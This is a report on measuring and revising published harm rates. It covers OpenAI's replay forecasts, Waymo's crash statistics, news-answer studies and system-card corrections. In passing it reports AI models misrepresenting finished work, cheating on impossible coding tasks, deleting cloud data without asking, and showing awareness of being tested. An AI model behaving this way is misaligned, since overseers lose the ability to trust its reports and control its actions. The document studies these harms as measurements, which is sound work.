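Its errors were about 37 times as large for six harms linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, since most of the predictions were close. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar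 to that in real use, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those messages.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. In the extended study, the error for one harm, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

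Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. They warn that the judge may favor OpenAI's models. They had no real-use rates from the other companies, so they couldn't test whether WildChat predicts those models' harm rates.

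### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would violate its harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. It called the method experimental and said that some estimates had significant biases.

OpenAI did not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it says it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates, and that it will prioritize such checks in future. It could have run the new simulation on the old GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the restated forecast with real use, which would have tested the new method, though only in hindsight. When GPT-5.6 came out, GPT-5.4 was still the only model in the series with published forecasts that the team had fixed before seeing the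 real rates and then checked.

OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, less than a sixth of the 56 it had forecast for GPT-5.5. But when it ran both models through the new simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic rather than from a better model.

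OpenAI did test the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. It also calculated how large an error chance alone could cause. If the real and simulated samples contain k₁ and k₂ cases of a harm, and the true rates are equal, the two measured rates will differ by less than a factor of

e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

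about 90% of the time. With 10 cases in each sample the factor is 2.1, and with 100 in each it is 1.26. An error of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable for a harm with 10 cases in each sample but points to a flaw in the simulation for a harm with 100. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behavior were too large for that.

One later forecast has some support from real use. Replays of coding sessions from OpenAI's staff suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

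OpenAI also checked the models' reasoning for awareness of being tested in the replayed staff coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness alone explains Astra's better behavior, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal such awareness.

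## How published rates have changed after release

One of the longest public records of a harm rate comes from driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has compared its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers since 2023, and its data have grown from 7 million miles with no human driver to more than 270 million. Waymo must report every injury crash to the US road safety regulator, so it doesn't need to sample. Its rates still have confidence intervals, because chance affects how many crashes happen in a given number of miles.

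### Three crashes or four

In December 2023, Waymo (2023) announced that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the claim, used data on very few crashes. Its July 2024 version counted three injury crashes in 7.14 million miles, or 0.41 per million, compared with an estimated 2.80 for human drivers in the same cities. The 95% interval for the reduction was 51% to 98%.

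In October 2024, Kusano and colleagues published another version covering the same miles, but with four injury crashes. The reduction fell to 80%, with an interval from 44% to 96%. The extra crash was in Phoenix, where the difference from human drivers was no longer statistically significant.

The new version also seems to contain an error. It gives the upper end of the interval for Phoenix as 3.2 crashes per million miles, but the paper's formula gives 1.6. The upper end for San Francisco is also 3.2, although the cars had driven only a third as far there. In August 2026, Waymo's research page for the study by Kusano and colleagues still showed the old headline figure, an 85% reduction.

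### Two changes of method in one release

The fourth crash probably came from a new way of classifying injuries. In September 2024, Waymo opened the Safety Impact Data Hub, a website that publishes regular comparisons. The first release covered 22 million miles. *Waymo debuts new data hub to showcase its safety* (Gopal, 2024) reported 84% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, 73% fewer injury crashes and 48% fewer crashes reported to the police.

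A month later, the company changed how it counted its own injury crashes and how it estimated the human rate. Waymo (2025) explains the changes in its release notes and credits feedback from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for some of them. The first release had left out crashes whose injury severity was "unknown", even when someone had alleged an injury. Staff now read the case descriptions and included the crashes with an alleged injury. They also added one crash because of an amended report, and another in which a rider fell off a minibike before the empty minibike hit a Waymo car. In all, staff added six earlier crashes to the injury count.

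The human benchmark had been an average for all driving in each county. Robotaxis do more of their driving in dense areas, where people crash more often, so Waymo reweighted the benchmark to match where its cars drive. This raised the benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 injury crashes per million miles.

The published reduction of 73% implies about 18 injury crashes in 22 million miles. The table shows roughly how each change would have affected that figure.

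| Injury crashes counted | Reduction, old benchmark | Reduction, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (old rule) | 72% | 79% |
| 24 (new rule) | 63% | 72% |

Each change alone would have moved the result by 7 to 9 percentage points, but together they nearly cancelled out, so someone who compared only the headline percentages could easily have missed both.

In January 2025, Waymo corrected one of its data files, which had still used the old injury rule and wrongly marked eight crashes as having no injuries. The published rates did not change because they had used the new rule.

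The company has also dropped some comparisons. In June 2025 it stopped showing police-reported crashes on the hub, because California's police data omit many crashes that only damage property. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop making comparisons for crashes involving any property damage, because the regulator had changed which minor crashes companies must report and no data on human drivers followed the new rule.

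Both reasons are sound, but these were also Waymo's least favorable comparisons. In the study of 7.1 million miles, its rate of crashes with any damage was only 9% below the main human benchmark, and the difference was not significant. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) offers some reassurance from an independent study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

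### From 127 million to 271 million miles

The four most recent releases use much the same method, so they show the effect of extra data more clearly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) describes the first. The hub shows its intervals for these reductions only in charts, so the table gives exact intervals calculated from the hub's numbers, treating the human benchmark as known.

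| Data through | Million miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 81% (77% to 85%) | 90% (71% to 98%) |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 82% (78% to 85%) | 92% (77% to 98%) |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 94% (82% to 99%) |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The number of crashes behind each percentage is easy to recover. If Waymo had d fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of r, then its own count was

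d × (1 − r) / r

For data through June 2026, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply that its cars had 3 such crashes (55 × 0.0518 / 0.9482). The figures for September 2025 and the two releases in between also imply 3. The reduction rose from 90% to 95% because the cars drove another 144 million miles while the count stayed at 3.

The release before these shows how much one crash can matter. EVMagz reported 91% fewer serious injuries over 96 million miles through June 2025, which is consistent with two serious-injury crashes. The third crash then lowered the reduction to 90%, even though the mileage had grown by a third.

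The latest count may be incomplete. Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports, and if it can't get a report before publication, it marks the case as "unknown". A later release could therefore add a serious crash to a period Waymo has already covered. One more serious crash would lower the latest reduction from 95% to 93%.

Accounts of the same data also differ slightly. For March 2026, EVwire reported 45 fewer serious-injury crashes and 306 fewer airbag crashes, while Waymo's hub page lists 47 and 305. The rounded percentages match.

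The injury estimate barely changed, and its interval narrowed only slightly. The number of crashes used for the estimate roughly doubled, from 94 to 183, which shrinks the relative margin of error by a factor of about 1.4.

Each release includes all earlier miles, so the cumulative rate is slow to reflect recent changes. Between April and June 2026, the cars drove 50.7 million miles and the count rose by 27 injury crashes, a rate of 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 over all earlier miles. If the rate had stayed the same, 27 or fewer of the 183 total crashes would fall within that many miles about 10% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

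A deterioration would be just as hard to see in the total. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%. Waymo says it pools software versions because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its service, but it makes the headline figure a poor measure of the newest software.

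### Uncertainty in the human benchmark

The human benchmark can change when Waymo's cars start driving in different places. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate fell 24% between the September 2025 and June 2026 releases, from 0.88 to 0.67 per million miles, while the city's human benchmark fell from 7.91 to 6.71. Waymo says in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that it unified its service area around San Francisco Bay and added airport trips. Its cars probably now do more of their driving where people crash less often. Relative to the benchmark, Waymo's rate fell by only about 10%, so more than half of the apparent improvement may come from the change in where its cars drive.

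The injury benchmark also depends on an estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the latest reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, well outside the interval of 79% to 85%. Some adjustment is clearly right, since human drivers do leave crashes unreported, but driving more miles won't make its size any more certain. Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between cities and that an interval for the adjustment is hard to compute.

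For minor crashes, the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. In the study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage in San Francisco was 57% above a benchmark based on police data, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and 70% below a benchmark based on recordings from human-driven ride-hailing cars. The two comparisons counted slightly different sets of Waymo crashes, but most of the gap came from the human rates, which were 10.5 per million miles in the police data and 64.9 in the ride-hailing recordings.

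### Two studies of AI answers about the news

Waymo kept adding miles to the same count. In two studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, the second was a new measurement rather than an addition to the first, although the two look like a similar series.

The BBC published the first study in February 2025. According to ASIS International, 51% of the answers in it had significant issues. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, that October. For this study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

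The rate therefore appears to have fallen by 6 percentage points, from 51% to 45%. But ASIS International also gives a rate of 37% for the later study. That figure most likely covers only the BBC's part of the study, because the EBU reports some improvement on the BBC's earlier results. If so, the BBC's rate fell by 14 points, and adding broadcasters from other countries and languages hid more than half of that improvement in the overall rate.

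Sample size doesn't push a measured rate up or down, but it affects how much of a change could be due to chance. The margin of error is about ±5 points for a sample of 400 answers and ±2 for one of 3,000, so a 6-point difference between samples of those sizes would only just exceed the sampling error. The 14-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, because its margin would be roughly ±9 to ±11 points even if the BBC's part of the later study had only 100 to 150 answers. The real margins are probably wider, because several assistants answered the same questions and a difficult question can cause errors in all of them.

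Newer models are a plausible reason for the BBC's lower rate, but the questions and graders could have changed too. News questions go out of date, and different journalists may judge the same fault more or less strictly. To isolate the effect of the models, the BBC would have needed to give old and new versions the same questions and have the same people grade the answers without knowing which version wrote each one.

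The headline rate also depends on which assistants are included. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so leaving out Gemini would have lowered the headline rate by about 10 points. The full report by the EBU and BBC also gives 72% for Gemini, but that is the share of answers with significant sourcing issues, not a revision of the 76%.

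Both studies used prepared questions, so neither gives a failure rate for everyday use.

### Corrections in model reports

Some AI companies' system cards include a log of later changes. Most of the entries below correct mistakes, and several concern how well a model performs a task rather than how often it causes harm.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains a simple example. The company lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01% after finding nine more questions that the model had solved improperly. The test has 1,266 questions, so the number of correct answers fell from 946 to 937:

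937 / 1,266 = 74.01%

Anthropic did not rerun the test, so the new score counts all nine answers as wrong, although the model might have solved some of those questions properly on a second attempt. At its usual success rate, it would have solved about seven, for a score of around 74.5%. Either way, the change is small compared with the test's sampling margin of about ±2.4 points. BrowseComp is a capability test, so the correction doesn't change any estimate of harm.

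The correction to Anthropic's Claude 4 system card is more relevant to harm rates. In September 2025, about four months after the models' release, the company corrected its figures for impossible coding tasks. These tasks can't be completed as set, so they show whether a model will cheat, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. The figures are failure rates on a challenge set, not on ordinary programming.

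OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It corrected the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria that doctors wrote. A low score can point to unsafe advice or just an incomplete answer, so it measures capability rather than a harm rate. OpenAI also updated the card's alignment tests in an appendix. These tests look for misbehavior such as deception, so they are more relevant to harm, but they too use chosen scenarios.

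A reader found a chart of the "dishonesty rate" in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview that appeared to be mislabeled. A wrong label can mislead people as badly as a wrong number. For example, if a chart labeled "dishonesty" showed honest answers, the worst model would look like the best. The measurements could still be right, in which case a new label would fix the problem. This report treats the error as suspected because confirming it would require the underlying data or a statement from Anthropic.

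### A revised verdict on risk

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lowered a verdict from an earlier report. The verdict was a judgment about overall risk, not a rate. To make such a judgment, a company has to weigh test results, safeguards, possible misuse and gaps in its own knowledge, so no sample size would determine the verdict.

A verdict can also change while every measured rate stays the same. A company might discover a weakness in a safeguard, or decide that an old argument was less convincing than it had thought. Readers therefore can't conclude from a new verdict alone that any harm has become more or less common.

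### Which errors get corrected

These cases include all four causes of change: more data, mistakes, new methods and real drift. Some have more than one cause.

| Case | What the figure measures | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 127 to 271 million miles | Crashes in real use | Update, with changes in where the cars drive |
| Waymo's injury rule and benchmark, October 2024 | Crashes in real use | Restatement, plus one amended report |
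| Waymo's data file, January 2025 | Labels for individual crashes | Correction, with no change to the rates |
| BBC and EBU news studies | Failures on prepared questions | New study; possible drift mixed with a new population and new graders |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | Capability | Correction |
| Claude 4, impossible coding tasks | Failures on a challenge set | Correction |
| GPT-6 Astra, HealthBench | Capability | Correction |
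| GPT-6 Astra, alignment tests | Misbehavior in chosen scenarios | Revision, cause unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, dishonesty chart | Misbehavior in tests | Suspected labeling error |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Overall judgment of risk | Revised judgment, not a rate |

Some companies have published corrections that made their products look worse. Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp score, and Waymo added injury crashes to its count. Detailed data also seem to help outsiders find problems. Waymo publishes a list of individual crashes, which let other people check how it had classified each one. Readers of a system card often have only a percentage or a chart, so they can spot an inconsistency but usually can't work out the right number.

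The record contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't show how often published figures are wrong. A company may fix a chart without logging the change, and some mistakes go unnoticed, as the one in OpenAI's forecast study, a mistyped rate, could have. A company with a long list of corrections may be careless, or it may check its work more thoroughly than its competitors.

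The balance between favorable and unfavorable corrections is equally hard to interpret. Suppose companies make 100 errors, 50 that understate their models' harm rates and 50 that overstate them. If staff investigate alarming results more closely, they might find 40 of the overstatements but only 20 of the understatements. Published corrections would then favor the companies two to one, even though the errors were evenly split. Estimating the true balance would require rechecking a random sample of published figures, including those nobody had questioned.

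## When a published rate should be revised

Revising a rate requires redoing the calculation behind it, and the percentage alone isn't enough for that. A rate of 0.04% could mean 2 failures in 5,000 conversations, with an exact interval of 0.005% to 0.14%, or 400 failures in a million, with an interval of 0.036% to 0.044%. New data could easily fit the first result but conflict with the second.

### What a published rate must state

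The table shows a complete entry for the chatbot company's 41 failures in 100,000 conversations. The company had already published a bound based on the first 1,000 conversations, so the entry is version 2.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Dangerous advice, as defined in version 1.2 of the company's policy |
| Failures and sample | 41 in 100,000, or 0.041% |
| Unit | Conversation |
| Population | Logged-in adults using the consumer app; leaves out business customers and people who opted out, who account for about 30% of all conversations |
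| Dates | 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Model version | Model A, build of 20 February, with its normal safeguards and standing instructions |
| Sampling weights | All equal; each of 200 million conversations had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection |
| Grader | AI grader 3.1 flagged 138 conversations; staff read them all and confirmed 41 |
| Measured grader errors | 97 false flags, already removed; staff found no failures in 10,000 random unflagged conversations, so missed cases add at most 0.03 percentage points (95% confidence) |
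| Interval | 0.029% to 0.056%; two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson, sampling error only |
| Stopping rule | Sample sizes of 1,000 and 100,000, both fixed before grading began |
| Version | 2, published 4 May 2026; adds 99,000 conversations to version 1 of 6 April (0 in 1,000, upper bound 0.3%) |
| Next scheduled revision | 3 August 2026 |

The line on grader errors matters as much as the interval, because missed cases could raise the upper limit from 0.056%, which accounts only for sampling error, to nearly 0.09%. The company has to state its stopping rule because readers can't work it out from the data. If the sample is uneven, the entry needs separate counts and weights for each group, because the pooled count means little.

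Most of this table would be blank for OpenAI's October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations. OpenAI gives the units and a short description of each harm, but dates the figures only to "current production traffic". It gives sample sizes for its experts' comparisons of model answers (677, 630 and 507) but not for the rates. It explains in a footnote that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but doesn't give the rate of false positives or missed cases. If OpenAI lowered its rate for psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.05%, outsiders couldn't tell whether fewer users showed signs of either or the grader had become stricter.

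### Rules for official statistics

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recognizes three kinds of revision to published statistics. Routine revisions happen "when additional information from the providers of the source data becomes available". Major revisions follow rarer events, such as a census or "a change in the concepts, definitions and/or classifications", and Eurostat announces them well in advance. Unscheduled revisions usually correct errors. For harm rates, these correspond roughly to updates, restatements and corrections.

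Eurostat's policy on errors defines an error as the release of incorrect data "due to a handling error or input of wrong data or missing data". Sampling variation doesn't fit that definition, so an estimate isn't an error just because later data change it. Eurostat corrects both significant and less significant errors, but treats the significant ones as more urgent. Staff fix a wrong headline figure in a news release immediately, and have up to 30 working days to fix a less significant error.

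Eurostat judges how significant an error is largely by whether it could damage Eurostat's reputation. An AI company shouldn't copy that test, because an error that makes a model look safer than it is might embarrass nobody for months while people keep relying on the figure.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025) tells producers of statistics to release revisions and corrections "transparently and as soon as possible", and to be clear about "the nature and scale of change". When methods change, producers should give advance notice and, where possible, recalculate figures for earlier periods to keep the series consistent. The code applies to official statistics, but other organizations, including AI companies, can adopt its principles voluntarily.

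None of these rules sets a minimum change that requires a revision. DSIT comes closest, defining a revision as "substantial" if it falls outside the normal range for that statistic. Substantial revisions need a more detailed explanation. Few harm rates have enough history to establish a normal range for revisions, so the published interval is the obvious substitute.

### The EU's code for AI models

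The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's requirements for these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

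A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". Its examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, behavior or use
- serious incidents or near misses
- developments suggesting that "the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate"

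The developer must also supply an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog recording what changed and why.

None of these triggers is a numerical rate. The code lets developers express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". It mentions large enough samples and statistical power as ways to show that a test is sound, but sets no minimum for either. The six-month rule exempts models whose capabilities and behavior haven't changed. A larger sample from the same model therefore requires no update unless it undermines the earlier assessment.

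A developer could still set its own numeric threshold. Measure 7.2 requires the report to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and Measure 7.6 gives the occurrence of one of those conditions as its first example of a reason to update. If the developer listed "an upper bound above 0.1% for this harm", crossing 0.1% would become a reason to update. This works only for harms that count as systemic risks, but the code tells developers to consider risks to public mental health when they draw up their list of possible systemic risks.

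### California's law on misleading statements

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", but exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The California Legislature's analysis lists that exemption among the changes that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

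The numbers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk describe a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That is very different from a rate of emotional reliance or harassment. Developers must publish a new report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but the law does not require them to revise a rate they have already published.

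Even so, the rule on misleading statements could push a company to correct mistakes about the most serious risks. A company that honestly reported an upper bound of 0.3%, then found failures in a larger sample, would probably have little to fear. If its staff found a bug and it kept quoting the old figure, it would find it much harder to argue that it had acted in good faith. The wording doesn't make clear whether leaving an old figure on a website counts as repeating the statement.

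### Four decisions for the chatbot company

In April the company reported no failures in 1,000 conversations and an upper bound of 0.3%. In May it found 41 failures in 100,000, or 0.041%. This calls for an update rather than a correction, because the new rate is well below the April bound. The May entry should say that the one-sided upper bound fell from 0.3% to 0.053%. It should not say that the rate rose from zero or fell from 0.3%, because the company never measured either rate.

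Suppose the April announcement had instead said that the model posed "no risk" of dangerous advice. The count of 0 in 1,000 would still be correct, but the claim would have been wrong from the day it appeared. With 200 million conversations a month, a bound of 0.3% allows as many as 600,000 failures a month. The company should correct the wording to "no failures in 1,000 conversations, which puts the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence", even if nobody ever finds a failure. Eurostat's policy also calls for correcting faulty comments and explanations that accompany data. Once the 41 failures are found, the company needs to log the correction to the wording separately from the update to the number, because a single note about "new data" would hide the mistake.

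In June an engineer finds two faults in the grading script. It cut off long conversations, which hid 6 real failures, and it counted 5 harmless conversations as failures because of a mislabeled field. The true count in the sample is 42, so the rate moves from 0.041% to 0.042%. The published rate should still be corrected, because the two errors nearly canceled in March and may not cancel again. If a new safeguard cut the real failures from 42 to 14, the faulty script would find about 12 of them and add the same 5 false ones, giving 17. The company would then report a fall of 59% when the real one was 67%.

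England's *Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics* likewise treats errors in "either the data or the methodology" as grounds for a correction. Fixing a known weakness is a restatement rather than a correction. Regrading the March sample with a better grader would be an example, because the entry already says that the current grader may miss some cases.

In July the company releases model B and finds 22 failures in 100,000 conversations. Model B needs its own entry, with a rate of 0.022%. Model A's rate of 0.041% stays unchanged, because it still describes that model in March, and someone investigating an incident from that month will need it. The company can add a note that model A is no longer current.

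The entry should name the exact build, because a product name can cover several, and scores that differ between builds can all be correct. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card says that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch.

The company can leave model A's entry in place, but it has to correct any mistakes in the original report. DCMS usually corrects only the latest edition of a series, which works when that edition repeats all the earlier periods, but a report on model A may never have another edition.

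### How often to revise

The main argument for revising often is that people use the latest figure they can find. A support service that planned for the April bound would prepare for up to 600,000 failures a month, although the May estimate implies about 82,000. People also repeat old figures, as they did with OpenAI's October 2025 rates, and each month of delay gives an outdated figure more time to spread.

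Most of the movement between rates published frequently is chance. If the company graded 25,000 conversations a week at a steady failure rate of 0.041%, it would expect about 10 failures a week. Typical weeks would have between 7 and 13, for weekly rates between 0.028% and 0.052%. Adding one such week to the original 100,000 conversations would typically move the pooled rate by less than 0.003 percentage points, and readers would learn almost nothing from the change. The company can put weekly counts in a data file for specialists and change its headline rate less often.

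Fixed versions with scheduled updates make comparison easier. Two people who cite version 2 mean the same number, and a regulator can check a decision against the figure that was public at the time. A schedule also removes some discretion over when to publish. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, announces release dates in advance partly so that nobody can hold back or delay unfavorable results.

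If a published rate is revised only on fixed dates, its errors remain until the next date. AI models also change quickly. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 after about four weeks, so a quarterly schedule could have skipped GPT-5.1. Fixed dates can also require reports on models that haven't changed, which takes time from people who could be testing new ones. It makes more sense to tie scheduled figures to model releases, with a maximum time between updates, and to correct errors outside the schedule.

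Figures that change often can still be easy to cite if the company keeps every old version. A change log alone isn't enough. In the Astra card's log, the entry on the corrected HealthBench scores gives the date and the cause but not the old scores or the size of the change. Another entry says that OpenAI removed a chart "to reduce confusion". Someone who had cited that chart would need the earlier version of the card to check what it showed.

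#### Trust

Frequent revisions may make the public suspicious. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for May's job growth by 125,000, the largest such cut since 1983 outside the pandemic, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *White House defends labor official firing amid data credibility concerns*. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner the same day. The administration said the commissioner had made the revisions to embarrass the president, but commissioners have no part in producing the estimates, as the American Statistical Association notes in *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025).

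The bureau revised its figures because some employers answer its survey late. The figures usually settle after three months. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025), leaders of the American Economic Association said the revisions reflected a commitment to accuracy, "not failure or bias". Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, worried that erratic revisions could erode public trust. The episode gives some support to both views, since the revisions followed a known routine but the bureau was still accused.

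Publishing the uncertainty from the start may help readers accept later revisions. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, a randomized online experiment in the UK, some people saw only a single figure for GDP and others also saw a description of how uncertain it was. Numerical descriptions brought people's expectations closer to the real uncertainty and did not lower their trust in the statistical office. The experiment didn't test revisions, and a company reporting on its own product has a stronger motive to distort the figures than a statistical office. Still, a reader who has seen a range of 0.029% to 0.056% has less reason to be alarmed when the estimate changes from 0.041% to 0.047%.

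#### Selective correction

A company that can revise whenever it likes can quickly fix errors that make it look bad and delay fixing the rest. Scheduled updates reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone still chooses which figures to check before each date. The company should write down its checks in advance, apply them to flattering and unflattering figures alike, and publish the checks along with the changes. The Central Statistics Office's *Guiding Principles* note that European rules require statistical offices to analyze their revisions regularly. For harm rates, such an analysis could show whether corrections that lower the rate appear faster than those that raise it.

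A strict duty to correct might also lead companies to publish less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argued that the risk of liability under the law gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. This is a serious worry for figures that companies publish voluntarily. Separating updates from corrections helps, because a company can then add data without admitting a mistake. But companies can still choose not to publish unless someone requires them to.

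#### Decisions that depend on a threshold

Suppose the company has promised to restrict a feature if the harm rate exceeds 0.05%, and the true rate stays at exactly 0.05%. It grades a new sample of 100,000 conversations each quarter and acts on the observed rate. Over four quarters, there is about an 87% chance that some results will exceed 0.05% and others won't, so the company would probably impose or lift the restriction at least once even though the true rate hadn't changed.

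It is better to change course only when the whole 95% interval lies on the other side of the threshold. Revising less often would reduce the number of reversals but leave each decision just as arbitrary. With 100,000 conversations, the exact interval is entirely below 0.05% if there are 36 failures or fewer, and entirely above it if there are 65 or more. With any number in between, including the company's 41, the rate could be on either side of the threshold. The company has to say in advance what it will do in that case, and for a severe harm it should keep the restriction until the whole interval is below the limit.

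### When to revise before the scheduled date

Most new data can be added at the next scheduled update. A published rate should be revised sooner if the new data exclude the old interval, the estimate crosses a decision threshold, or the rate is known to contain an error.

New data exclude the old interval when their own interval lies completely outside it. The company's old interval is 0.029% to 0.056%. If the company grades another 100,000 conversations, it would have to find at least 72 failures, or at most 18, to exclude that interval. The chance of such a result is below 1% if the rate has not changed, about 10% if it has risen by half, and nearly 90% if it has doubled. The rule therefore usually detects large changes but leaves most moderate ones for the scheduled update.

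The batch comparison described earlier can detect smaller differences, but a company that ran it every month at the 5% level would soon get a false alarm. Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm even under the stricter rule. If the company uses a confidence sequence for the new data and keeps the old 95% interval fixed, the chance that the two ever fail to overlap is at most 10% as long as the rate stays the same.

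A gap between the harm rates in two batches doesn't show which rate needs changing. If both batches come from March and the company graded them in the same way, the rate can't have drifted between them, so the company should look for a fault in the sampling or grading before pooling them. If the new batch comes from May, the company should publish a May rate promptly and change the March rate only if it finds a mistake there.

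An update that crosses a threshold can matter even when the old and new intervals agree. Suppose a hospital will use the chatbot only if the harm rate is below 0.1%. The April upper bound of 0.3% was too high to show this, but the May bound of 0.053% is low enough, even though the May data are consistent with the April result. The hospital's decision depends on the update, so the company shouldn't hold it back until August. The company should publish unfavorable updates just as promptly. In a later sample of 100,000, the one-sided upper bound would pass 0.1% at 84 failures, an observed rate of only 0.084%. The company would then have to withdraw its claim that the rate is below 0.1%, even though the true rate might well be below that.

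The company could abuse this rule by choosing the threshold after seeing the data. To prevent this, the company should list its thresholds in the original entry and state whether it compares them with the estimate or the upper bound. Customers and regulators may have their own limits that the company doesn't know about, which is another reason to give the counts and let them calculate their own bounds.

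The company should correct errors regardless of the size of the change. If it corrected only "material" errors, the people deciding what was material would be the ones with the most to lose from a correction. To keep trivial fixes from burying important ones, the company can, for instance, put a notice at the top of the page when an error affects the headline rate or a decision, and record a misspelled model name only in the log.

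How quickly staff correct a rate can depend on the consequences of the error. When they know that a figure is wrong but need weeks to regrade the sample, they can follow DSIT's practice and immediately add a note to explain the problem and warn readers that the figure may change. Eurostat's limit of 30 working days seems reasonable for small errors. DCMS allows up to 12 months for minor errors, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model several times.
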